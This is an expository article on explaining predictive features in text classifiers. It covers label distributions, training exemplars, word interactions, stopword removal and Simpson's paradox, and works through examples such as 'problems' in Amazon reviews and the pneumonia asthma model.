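# Explaining predictive features through training data: label distributions, examples and usage context

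## Why can a list of important features leave people puzzled?

Feature importance explanations, among the most common ways to explain what a machine learning model does, list the parts of the input, such as the words of a text, that push the model toward its output. Such a list can be accurate and still make no sense to the reader. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained models to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and found that the word "problems" counted toward a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" counted toward a negative one.

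Both words have ordinary explanations. Happy customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". Customers tend to mention "fit" when a part did not fit, because few people praise a product for meeting the minimum. A ranked list of words shows none of this, so someone who finds "problems" high in the positive column may well conclude that the model is broken. One remedy is to look at how the word is used in the texts on which the model was trained.

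### How a classifier weighs words

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, or labels. It uses features, measurable properties of the text; here each feature stands for one word. Training adjusts the classifier to examples whose labels are already known. Qu and colleagues labeled one-star reviews negative and five-star reviews positive, and trained a separate classifier for each of five product categories on 200,000 reviews, half negative and half positive.

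Their classifiers were logistic regressions, which are among the simplest classifiers. The model computes a sum, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one term for each word in its vocabulary. If the word is absent from the review, x is zero. Otherwise x grows with how often the word occurs there and how rare it is in other reviews. The sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a positive label, where the odds are the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Training picks the coefficients w, along with b, that make the known labels as probable as possible. A term of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a positive label, and a term of −0.7 roughly halves them.

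Each word contributes to this sum separately. Before training, Qu and colleagues also removed stopwords, which are very frequent words that carry little content. Standard stopword lists include "no" and "not", so the classifier probably received little more than "problems" from "no problems at all", without the negation that would explain the coefficient to a reader.

Coefficients measure global importance, which is a word's effect across all texts. Local importance is its effect on a single prediction. In a logistic regression, this is the word's term in the sum for that text. More complex models have no such term, so LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, estimates local importance instead. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results,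 giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of that small model are the local importances. A word can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all in a given text, or the reverse. With either measure, the user learns that word x counts toward label y, but not why.

### Where surprising features come from

Qu and colleagues estimated how surprising a word's coefficient would be to people. They used a language model called BART to compute how likely the word was to convey positive sentiment in reviews of a given kind of product. For 600 words, these estimates correlated with people's own guesses at 0.91. A word was a paradox if BART rated it below 0.2 but its coefficient was strongly positive, as with "problems". Words rated nearer the middle had no obvious leaning, so their coefficients were puzzling whether positive or negative.

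Sometimes a surprising feature is a sign of overfitting or of an artifact in the data. A model overfits when it learns coincidences in its training examples that don't recur in new ones. For example, a rare word may appear mostly in positive reviews by chance. An artifact comes from the way someone collected the data, so it can persist in new examples collected the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, yet one of its important words was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were labeled atheism.

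In other cases the surprising feature reflects a real regularity that is hard to see from the word alone, as with "fit". Qu and colleagues study only these cases, and "unintuitive feature" is used here in their narrower sense, to mean a feature that the model uses and that also predicts the label in test data, though people do not see why. The test-data requirement screens out overfitting, but it would not have excluded "Posting", because the held-out posts came from the same collection as the training posts. Ruling out an artifact takes data from another source, or a person who checks how the word got there. For Amazon reviews the danger is probably small, because the test reviews are much the same as those in the real task.

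*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half written by crowdworkers told to imagine a stay. The word "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake, which Lai and colleagues attribute to people naming the city when they invent a stay, where a real guest would name specific places. This may be a real fact about how people invent reviews, but "Chicago" reflects it only because every hotel in the dataset is in Chicago. In a review of a New York hotel, they point out, "Chicago" might be a specific point of comparison. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), who use language models to explain such words in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, expect fake reviews of New York hotels to name New York instead. The habit of naming the city may be general, even though the word "Chicago" is predictive because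 of this dataset. It's unclear whether professional fraudsters share the habit, and Lai and colleagues concede that imagined reviews may differ from malicious ones.

The best-known example of a surprising feature comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Some of them could have died if hospitals had followed the model and sent them home.

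The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers declined to use them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem, but they worried that they had no way of finding similar patterns in a model they could not read. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the coefficient and change its sign. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the team suspects the same cause. The pattern is real, not a result of overfitting or a collection error, but it still misleads anyone who takes it as advice about whom to treat.

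### What people do without an explanation

Qu and colleagues warn that people who get no explanation may make up wrong ones, citing *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022). That study supports a narrower point, because it didn't ask participants to explain their ratings. Its 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 review sentences with words colored at random, supposedly to show importance, and rated how important a given word had been to the model. Color had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but longer words, up to about eight letters, and words with strong sentiment also got higher ratings. One participant gave a red full stop a middling 3, being "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". People were judging importance to the model partly by their own sense of what matters. A follow-up with importance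 scores from a real model found the effect of word length again, but not the effect of sentiment.

Lai and colleagues found better evidence of invented reasons when they had 16 engineering graduate students think aloud while learning to spot fake hotel reviews. Twelve of them learned from training reviews with the important words colored. All twelve were confused about why those words pointed to fake or genuine reviews, and they "made up their own reasonings for ease of memory". Seven fell back on memorizing words or matching patterns. One participant theorized that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. Another remarked that a review had nothing specific to offer, which is close to the explanation the researchers favor, so not all the invented reasons were bad. The sample was small and unusual.

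The evidence that puzzling features reduce trust is more mixed. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded 26 people as they used a model's predictions to guess someone's income or profession. When participants disagreed with the weight on a feature, they took it as evidence against the prediction, which leads people to reject good predictions if the feature is in fact reliable. But some participants looked for an explanation that would justify the prediction. One saw the model predict "professor" while highlighting medical words, decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the answer. The study observed what people did with predictions and did not measure trust itself. Overall, its feature highlights made people more likely to follow wrong predictions.

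### Going back to the training data

Qu and colleagues built three tools to explain why a feature predicts a label, and tested them on 300 people. The word "minutes" illustrates what each tool does. It predicts a positive label in reviews of car products but a negative one in reviews of pet products, which looks like an error in one of the models.

- The label distribution is the share of positive and negative reviews among all the training reviews that contain "minutes".
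- Exemplars are training reviews retrieved because they contain the word, so that the user can read it in place.
- Contextual patterns are short phrases from the training data that make the link to a label plain, such as "5 minutes to install" on the positive side and "broke within minutes" on the negative.

The contradiction goes away once readers see the phrases. Buyers of car products write "minutes" to say that installation was quick, and buyers of pet products write it to say that the product did not last.

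### The model, the data and the world

It can be unclear what a feature's coefficient explains. The asthma coefficient describes the model correctly, since a history of asthma does lower the predicted risk. It also describes the data correctly, since patients with asthma died less often. But it is badly wrong as a description of how dangerous pneumonia is to someone with asthma who stays at home.

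Work on Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the features, makes the gap between model and data precise. The calculation needs the model's average output when only some features are known, so the unknown features have to be filled in. One option is to fill them in without regard to the known ones, which reflects only what the model computes. The other is to use values that usually accompany the known ones, which brings in the correlations in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tried both on a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index. The first method gave body mass index no importance, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features that the model did use.

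They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs the first method, because changing something the bank's model ignores will not change the decision. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model and is better off with the second, which recovered more of the 40 causal genes in a simulation with 1,000 genes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still uses this distinction. It describes a method that estimates importance without access to the model, and acknowledges that such estimates can only be true to the data.

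Label distributions, examples and contextual patterns describe the training data, so they would be the same for every model trained on the same reviews. They help explain logistic regression because its coefficients are fitted to the same co-occurrences of words and labels. But the classifier applies the same coefficient to "minutes" in "installs in minutes" and in "broke within minutes", and its computation contains nothing about installation. Phrases like "installs in minutes" explain how the coefficient came to be positive, but they are not reasons that the classifier uses. The data will not always explain why a feature matters. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, points to "suppressor variables", features that have no statistical relation to the label but that a model needs for its best performance. The label distribution for such a feature would be flat.

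The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most importance scores are associational and do not show the effect of changing something in reality unless strong assumptions hold about how the data arose. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes the asthma problem in general terms. A model trained on a mix of treated and untreated patients predicts risk "under current care", and a patient's risk may be low precisely because that care is good. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a talk on the pneumonia work, Caruana says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the care patients actually get, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

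The account of "fit" is also partly a claim about the world. Phrases from the training data can confirm that unhappy customers write that a part did not fit. But no collection of reviews containing "fit" can establish whether satisfied customers leave the word out because fitting is the least they expect, since that is a claim about their motives.

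## Why not explain a feature by its interactions with other words in the same text?

Anyone who reads "no problems" in a review can understand why the review is positive without knowing anything about the training data. Interaction methods similarly explain a feature using a single text, by measuring how the surrounding words change the effect of "problems". They need the model and the text but not the training examples, so people without access to the training data can use them. They also measure what the model computes, which cannot be determined from phrases in the training data.

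Interactions can also reveal differences between models trained on the same data. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) compared two neural networks trained to predict sentiment from the same labeled movie reviews. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", a small language model called DistilBERT predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". Counting how often "bad" occurs in positive and negative reviews could not explain the disagreement, because both networks learned from the same labeled reviews.

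### How to measure an interaction

A pairwise interaction is the part of two words' joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. If f is the model's output, the interaction is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

Suppose that a model gives these log-odds of a positive label (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "no" only | −0.5 |
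| "problems" only | −1.0 |
| Both | +1.5 |

The interaction is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0 = +3.0. The two words' separate effects add up to −1.5, but together the words reach +1.5. Alone, "problems" lowers the log-odds by 1.0, which cuts the odds of a positive label to about a third of what they were. When "no" is also present, adding "problems" raises the log-odds by 2.0, which multiplies the odds by about seven.

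The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose a model simply adds up its words' contributions, and two words each add 2 to the log-odds. Starting from even odds, the first word raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it only to 98%. The formula gives zero in log-odds but −0.28 in probability. The difference arises because a probability cannot go above 1, not because of what the words mean, so interactions here are in log-odds unless stated otherwise.

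The measured interaction between words also depends on what replaces an absent word and whether the rest of the text stays in. "Problems" may affect the prediction differently in an otherwise blank text than in a long complaint about a car battery.

### Three ways to estimate interactions

Janizek and colleagues call their method Integrated Hessians. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that scores one feature at a time. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, so it is possible to move gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text. Integrated Gradients tracks how sensitive the output is to a feature along the way and adds up the results. That score is itself a function of the whole input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the procedure a second time, to find out how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i. For two different features this gives

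Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α and β mark positions along the path. The second derivative is the rate at which one feature's effect changes as the other feature changes. It is the four-term difference over very small steps.

The result usually differs in size from the four-term difference. The function −0.5x₁ − 1.0x₂ + 3.0x₁x₂ reproduces the invented table when each x is 0 or 1. Its second derivative is 3.0 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ is 0.75. The pair counts twice, once in each order, which makes 1.5. The remaining 1.5 of the 3.0 goes into the words' own terms, which become +0.25 for "no" and −0.25 for "problems". All the terms add up to 1.5, the difference between the full text and the baseline. The method guarantees this total, which Janizek and colleagues consider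 essential for interpreting the scale of the scores.

One practical difficulty is that many networks consist of straight-line pieces, whose second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues smooth the corners between the pieces before computing the explanation, without retraining the network, so the scores strictly describe a slightly different model.

On movie reviews, their method found that "painfully", which by itself counted against a review, had a large positive interaction with "funny". It also found that several negative adjectives describing the same movie interacted positively with one another. They explain this counterintuitive result by noting that one such adjective is usually enough to make a sentence negative, so each further one adds less negativity than it would alone.

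In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) see this as a reason not to show people the interaction itself. A reader who sees a positive score on "bad" and "awful" will naturally think the pair counts in the movie's favor. Their method, Archipelago, therefore uses one calculation to find interacting words and another to score them.

To find them, Archipelago computes the four-term difference for every pair of words, replacing each absent word with a blank token. It does this once with the rest of the text present and once with it blanked out, then averages the squared results. It merges pairs that share a word into larger groups, so "not", "very" and "bad" can form one group. A group's score is the output for a text that is blank except for that group, minus the output for a fully blank text. In the invented example, "no problems" would score +1.5, the log-odds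 with both words minus the log-odds with neither.

Tsang and colleagues tested the scores on BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, by comparing them with people's sentiment ratings of phrases from movie reviews. For each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores, the correlation with the ratings was 0.836 for Archipelago and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. This is good evidence that Archipelago's scores are easier to read. But an interaction is not supposed to match the sentiment of a phrase, so the result is poor evidence that Integrated Hessians gets interactions wrong. Integrated Gradients, which scores words one at a time, reached 0.737, which suggests that much of a phrase's sentiment is available without interactions.

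Borisov and Kasneci (2022), in *Relational Local Explanations*, object to blanking words out, since the model may behave oddly on texts unlike those it was trained on. Instead, they shuffle the words of a sentence, sometimes replacing one word with a repeat of another. They record which words are neighbors in each shuffled version and fit a linear model that predicts the output from these pairs. A pair's coefficient estimates how the prediction changes when the two words are side by side, whereas the four-term difference compares the words' presence with their absence. Shuffled sentences are hardly natural either, though Borisov and Kasneci argue that shuffling keeps more of the original information than blanking does.

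Borisov and Kasneci tried their method and Integrated Hessians on the same DistilBERT model with the sentence "I do not like their customer support". For Integrated Hessians, the most negative pair was "like" and "their". Their own method singled out "not", in the pairs "not, support" and "do, not". Most people would have expected "not" and "like". Someone puzzled by "problems" could be just as puzzled by "like, their". Borisov and Kasneci judged the text results by eye and acknowledge that there is no good way yet to evaluate such explanations, because nobody knows the right answer for a real model.

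### A model that only adds has nothing to find

The classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews raise a more basic difficulty. Their output is a plain sum of word terms. If c stands for the constant and all the other words, the interaction between any two words is

(c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − (c + w₁x₁) − (c + w₂x₂) + c = 0.

This holds for every pair of words in every review. Integrated Hessians would return zero for each pair because the second derivative is zero, and Archipelago would find no groups. The shuffling method might still return some nonzero coefficients because it drops some words and repeats others, but those coefficients could not reflect an interaction between words in the model.

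There is one exception, which depends on how the x values are scaled. Qu and colleagues use a standard word weighting called TF-IDF for these values. Software often rescales them so that every review's list of numbers has the same overall length, and Qu and colleagues do not state whether theirs did. With rescaling, adding a word shrinks the values of all the others. Suppose two words have equal TF-IDF values and a coefficient of 1 each. Either word alone contributes 1.0. Together, each value falls to about 0.71, so the pair contributes 1.41 instead of 2, an interaction of −0.59. Any two words with the same values and coefficients would get the same −0.59, whether or not they are related. In a long review the effect nearly vanishes, because one more word hardly changes the list's overall length before rescaling. If the rescaled values themselves count as the features, the interaction is zero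 again.

A defender of interaction methods can fairly reply that this is a limitation of the classifier. The interaction appears if the model has "no problems" as a separate feature, or if it is a network that reads words in context. But the puzzle may then disappear too. The classifier gives "problems" a positive weight partly because it has no other way to use the phrase "no problems", and a model that can recognize the phrase is less likely to do so. Interaction methods would then work best on the models where puzzles caused by negation are least likely to arise.

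### The missing "no"

Qu and colleagues removed stopwords before training but do not name the list they used in their paper. They cite a textbook for NLTK and a paper on scikit-learn, two widely used software packages. The list in scikit-learn's *stop_words.py* contains "no", "not", "never", "without", "more" and "any". Removing these words would reduce both "no more problems" and "without any problems" to "problems".

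The stop word list from Snowball, a language-processing project, also contains "no" and "not" but omits "without". Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, examined 52 English lists and found that most remove "not". So the classifier very likely never received the "no".

The word "no" can be informative in a product review, but people usually drop stopwords like it on the assumption that they carry no information about a text. NLTK's textbook describes stopwords as words whose presence in a text "fails to distinguish it from other texts". Nothman and colleagues report that people often apply stopword lists without checking them, and that scikit-learn at first left its own list off by default because its contributor found that it didn't improve accuracy.

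Some negations probably remain as word fragments. According to Nothman and colleagues, scikit-learn splits words at apostrophes, and its stop word list does not contain the fragment "doesn". A review that says "doesn't fit" would give the classifier the features "doesn" and "fit", but the classifier still could not combine them because each has its own fixed coefficient.

Stopword removal and the additive model are separate obstacles. If "no" had stayed in, the logistic regression would have given it its own coefficient, but "problems" would still have contributed the same amount to the prediction with or without "no". Even a large neural network could not learn an interaction with "no" from reviews that no longer contain the word. An explanation drawn from the original reviews can get around both obstacles because people can still read the words that the filter removed.

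### Reasons that lie outside the text

Interactions can resolve more than simple cases such as negation. Qu and colleagues argue otherwise because interactions concern pairs of words, but "painfully funny" is not a negation, and Archipelago handles groups of any size. Work on larger groups continues in image classification, where *H-Sets* (2026) describes a method for finding sets of interacting features and compares it with Archipelago. In a model that reads context, an interaction between "minutes" and "install" could explain quite well why "minutes" counts in favor of a car product.

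Larger groups of words do not help when an association exists because people leave something out, as satisfied customers seem to do with "fit". Interaction methods can show that "fit" works together with "not" in an unhappy review. They cannot show that many happy reviews never mention the word, and "fit" is informative because of the contrast with those reviews. A participant in the experiment by Qu and colleagues gave a similar reason for another word: "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

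Fake hotel reviews contain such patterns too. In their later work, Qu and colleagues trace "Chicago" to a habit of repeating the hotel's full name, including the city. An interaction method might find that "Chicago" works together with the hotel's name, but it would not reveal that writers of fake reviews use full names more often than real guests do, because that takes a comparison across many reviews. The words "husband", "vacation" and "experience" also point to fakes. According to the explanation Qu and colleagues obtained from language models, these words come from made-up family stories that make a review more credible. This is a conjecture about a writing habit, which a review can show without containing any particular pair of words.

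The pneumonia model has the same problem, although its features aren't words. It predicts risk before the hospital decides on treatment, so it has no feature for the intensive care that protected patients with asthma. Interactions between asthma and the model's other features therefore can't show why the model links asthma to lower risk.

### One computation and many examples

Janizek and colleagues caution that interactions show what causes a model's output, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the real world. If a network has learned a misleading association, its interactions will reproduce it. A positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny" shows how DistilBERT handles the phrase, but not whether it learned this from a dozen reviews, from the much larger body of text it was trained on before them, or from similar phrases with other words.

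Training examples have the opposite weakness, because they are the same for every model trained on them, even two that disagree about "not bad". Interactions are the better place to start when explaining why a model misjudged a particular sentence, while the training data is better for explaining why "problems" has a positive coefficient across all reviews. With the classifiers of Qu and colleagues, only the training data can help. Qu and colleagues did not show interaction scores to their participants, so it is an open question which kind of explanation people understand better.

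The two approaches could also be combined. For a model that does combine words, one could run Archipelago on every training review that contains "minutes" and count how often each other word interacts with it. The result would resemble a list of contextual patterns, except that the model's behavior would determine which phrases appear. This would take a lot of computation, because a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs of words, and testing each pair in two contexts takes about 10,000 runs of the model.

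## What does a feature's label distribution show, and when does it mislead?

The simplest evidence that training data offers about a word is a count of the labels it comes with. For a word w and a label y, the label distribution is

P(y | w) = (training examples that contain w and have label y) / (training examples that contain w).

Qu and colleagues calculated this share for each puzzling word and drew it as a pie chart. For example, suppose a training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If a word occurs in 4,000 reviews and 2,800 of them are positive, its positive share is 70%.

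The 70% is calculated only from reviews that contain the word, so it doesn't show how common the word is among positive reviews. With 100,000 reviews of each kind, as in the sets Qu and colleagues used, the word would occur in only 2.8% of the positive reviews and 1.2% of the negative ones. Even a word with a share of 99% affects few predictions if few reviews contain it.

A feature can be split evenly between labels overall and still be strongly linked to opposite labels in different contexts. Suppose that 70% of car-product reviews containing "minutes" were positive, but only 30% of pet-product reviews containing it were. Pooling equal numbers of these two kinds of review would give 50%, the same as for a word with no link to sentiment.

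### Small counts and unequal labels

If another word occurs in 10 reviews and 7 of them are positive, its pie chart looks the same as the one for 2,800 out of 4,000. The evidence from 10 reviews is much weaker, because a word with no link to sentiment would still have 7 or more positive reviews out of 10 about 17% of the time. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true share in about 95% of samples, runs from roughly 40% to 89% for the 10 reviews and from 68.6% to 71.4% for the 4,000.

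A word that occurs in only one review, a positive one, has a positive share of 100% and infinite log-odds. A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary examples to the count. With one extra positive and one extra negative review, this word drops from 100% to 67%. The word with 7 positive reviews out of 10 also drops to 67% (8 out of 12), while the word with 4,000 reviews stays at 70%. The number of examples to add is a matter of judgment, and adding more pulls rare words closer to the average.

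The share also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of all training examples that have the label. A share of 70% favors "positive" in a balanced set only because the base rate is 50%. If 90% of the reviews were positive, and the invented word still appeared in 2.8% of positive reviews and 1.2% of negative ones, its positive share would rise to 95%. A word with a share of 85% in that collection would look strongly positive on a pie chart, but 85% is below the base rate, so finding the word in a review should make a reader less confident that the review is positive. Smoothing also has to match the base rate, by adding nine imaginary positive reviews for each imaginary negative one.

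### Weight of evidence, mutual information and the z-statistic

One way to take the base rate out is to compare how often each group of customers uses the word. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio, log [P(w | positive) / P(w | negative)]. For the invented word it is log (2.8 / 1.2), or 0.85, in the balanced collection and in the lopsided one. It fits into a simple form of Bayes' rule:

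log-odds after seeing the word = log-odds before + weight of evidence.

In a balanced set, the log-odds before accounting for the feature are zero, so adding 0.85 gives a 70% share. In the lopsided set, they are 2.20, so adding 0.85 gives 3.05, which is a 95% share.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, recommend showing these two parts separately because people, including experts, often neglect base rates. In their example, a fever doubles the odds that a patient has the flu, so its weight of evidence is log 2, about 0.69, whether the flu is common or rare that month. Even so, when ten machine learning practitioners tried a tool based on this idea, some struggled with the concept of prior probability.

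Researchers looking for artifacts have more often used pointwise mutual information, log [P(y | w) / P(y)], which compares a word's share with the base rate. The invented word scores log (0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for "positive" and log (0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for "negative". The difference between the two scores, 0.85, is the weight of evidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that ranking words by pointwise mutual information in balanced data is the same as ranking them by their share, so words that occur only once go to the top. To avoid this, researchers have usually left out words below an arbitrary frequency cutoff.

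Gardner and colleagues instead use a z-statistic, which takes the number of examples into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected if the word had no link to the label, and n is the number of times the word occurs. The result is the distance between the two shares in standard errors. The table compares four invented words in balanced data.

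| Positive reviews among those with the word | Share | Weight of evidence | Mutual information | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 of 4,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 25 |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | infinite | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 31,875 of 62,500 | 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.0 |

Testing thousands of words will produce some large z-values by chance, so the threshold has to be high. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They corrected for the number of words, which put the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that occurs only 10 times cannot reach that threshold, even if all 10 examples have the same label.

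The last row of the table shows the opposite danger, that a trivial imbalance becomes highly significant given enough examples. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are very common and only slightly imbalanced. The z-statistic is good for ruling out chance, but the weight of evidence is a better measure of how strongly a word is associated with a label.

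### Is every predictive word suspect?

Some of the links between words and labels in SNLI are plainly artifacts. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 are labeled anything else. Whether one sentence contradicts another should depend on both sentences, but "nobody" predicts the label by itself because crowdworkers often used it when asked to write a contradiction. Such links persist in benchmarks for large language models, where *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) used logistic regressions on single words and word pairs to predict the answers.

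Gardner and colleagues go much further, arguing that in tasks that require understanding language, which they call competency problems, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and a positive movie review. A competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. The ideal dataset would therefore have an even label distribution for every word.

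They explain uneven distributions with a simple model of data collection. People start from a pool in which a word appears equally often with two labels, then reject a proportion r of the word's examples with one label. The other label's share becomes 1 / (2 − r), so rejecting 57% of the word's negative examples would produce the 70% share. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 70% but increases z.

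Gardner and colleagues' claim is only about tests of whether a machine understands language. They accept that "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to classify reviews accurately. The definition does little to help someone puzzled by "problems", since it puts "problems", "great" and "terrible" in the same category.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein objects that words can correlate with the same label for different reasons. Suppose a reviewer from a population that likes pizza writes "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews in that population. But changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas it's hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

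A word can affect the label even when its label distribution is even. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every share is 50%. Yet swapping "good" for "bad" changes the label every time. A model could memorize the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong, so balancing single words does not remove all the shortcuts. Balancing the pairs and all longer phrases too would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that people rely on default assumptions when context is missing, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and that a model without such assumptions would understand less.

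In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A director's name such as "Spielberg" is neither. "Not" is rarely sufficient but often necessary, so even a perfect reader has to use it. Label counts can't distinguish these properties. In an example from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a logistic regression for movie reviews has positive weights for "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also for "animated" and "spielberg". That paper calls a word's link to a label genuine if one would expect the word, all else being equal, to help determine the label.

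The word "problems" is hard to classify with this test. We wouldn't expect adding it to a review to make the review more positive, so its positive weight is not genuine in that sense. But satisfied customers do write "no problems", so the weight isn't an accident of one dataset either, as it is for "nobody". Deciding what kind of link this is takes some knowledge of how people write reviews, and Eisenstein draws the same conclusion about spurious correlations in general.

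### When the share and the coefficient disagree

A word's label distribution ignores every other word in the review. A logistic regression fits all its coefficients together, so each one describes what a word adds when the model already has the others. The two can even point in opposite directions. Suppose that people often write "great price", and that 2,000 reviews divide as follows (the numbers are invented):

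| | With "price" | Without "price" |
|---|---|---|
| With "great" | 720 of 900 positive (80%) | 90 of 100 positive (90%) |
| Without "great" | 20 of 100 positive (20%) | 270 of 900 positive (30%) |
| All reviews | 740 of 1,000 positive (74%) | 360 of 1,000 positive (36%) |

"Price" looks clearly positive on a pie chart because 90% of the reviews that mention it also contain "great". Among reviews that contain "great", those that mention the price are less often positive than those that don't, perhaps because some customers write that the price was great but the product broke. The same is true among reviews without "great".

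A logistic regression trained only on "price" would give the word a coefficient of +1.62, the difference between the log-odds of 74% and 36%. Trained on both words, without the usual penalty on large coefficients, it gives "great" +2.88 and "price" −0.64, so "price" now cuts the odds of a positive label roughly in half. Both coefficients for "price" are correct. A review that mentions the price is probably positive if we know nothing else about it, but once we know whether it contains "great", the mention is mild evidence that the review is negative.

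Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *De-paradox Tree* (2026), the most widely discussed cause is a third variable that influences both of the others. Here "great" plays a similar statistical role, although the word does not cause customers to be satisfied. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes a variant without a reversal, in which two things are related overall but not within any subgroup. If 80% of reviews with "great" and 30% of those without it were positive, whether or not they contained "price", then 75% of reviews with "price" would still be positive, but its coefficient would be zero.

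Splitting the reviews by one more word may not give a final answer. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) proves that a conclusion can reverse repeatedly as more factors are added. A classifier may use thousands of words at once, so the sign of one word's coefficient can depend on which other words are in the vocabulary.

Weight of evidence has a conditional version that makes the dependence visible. On its own, "price" has a weight of +0.85 in this example. If the reader already knows that the review contains "great", its weight is −0.06. The total for the two words is 1.19 in either order, but the split changes:

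- "price" first: +0.85 for "price", then +0.34 for "great";
- "great" first: +1.25 for "great", then −0.06 for "price".

The −0.06 is much smaller than the coefficient because it compares reviews that contain both words with all reviews that contain "great", nine-tenths of which mention the price. The coefficient compares reviews that contain both words with reviews that don't mention the price.

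This matters for the pie charts of Qu and colleagues, who treated the sign of a word's coefficient as the correct answer. If the word's label distribution leans the other way, the chart leads people to the wrong answer. Such reversals are probably uncommon among the words they used, which came from the 200 highest and 200 lowest coefficients for each product category, but people can't detect one from the pie chart alone.

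### Whether the model uses the word

A logistic regression has a single coefficient for the word "problems", but a neural network has no such number. The label distribution can't replace it, because that distribution is the same for every model trained on the same reviews. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that mutual information and the z-statistic have the same limitation.

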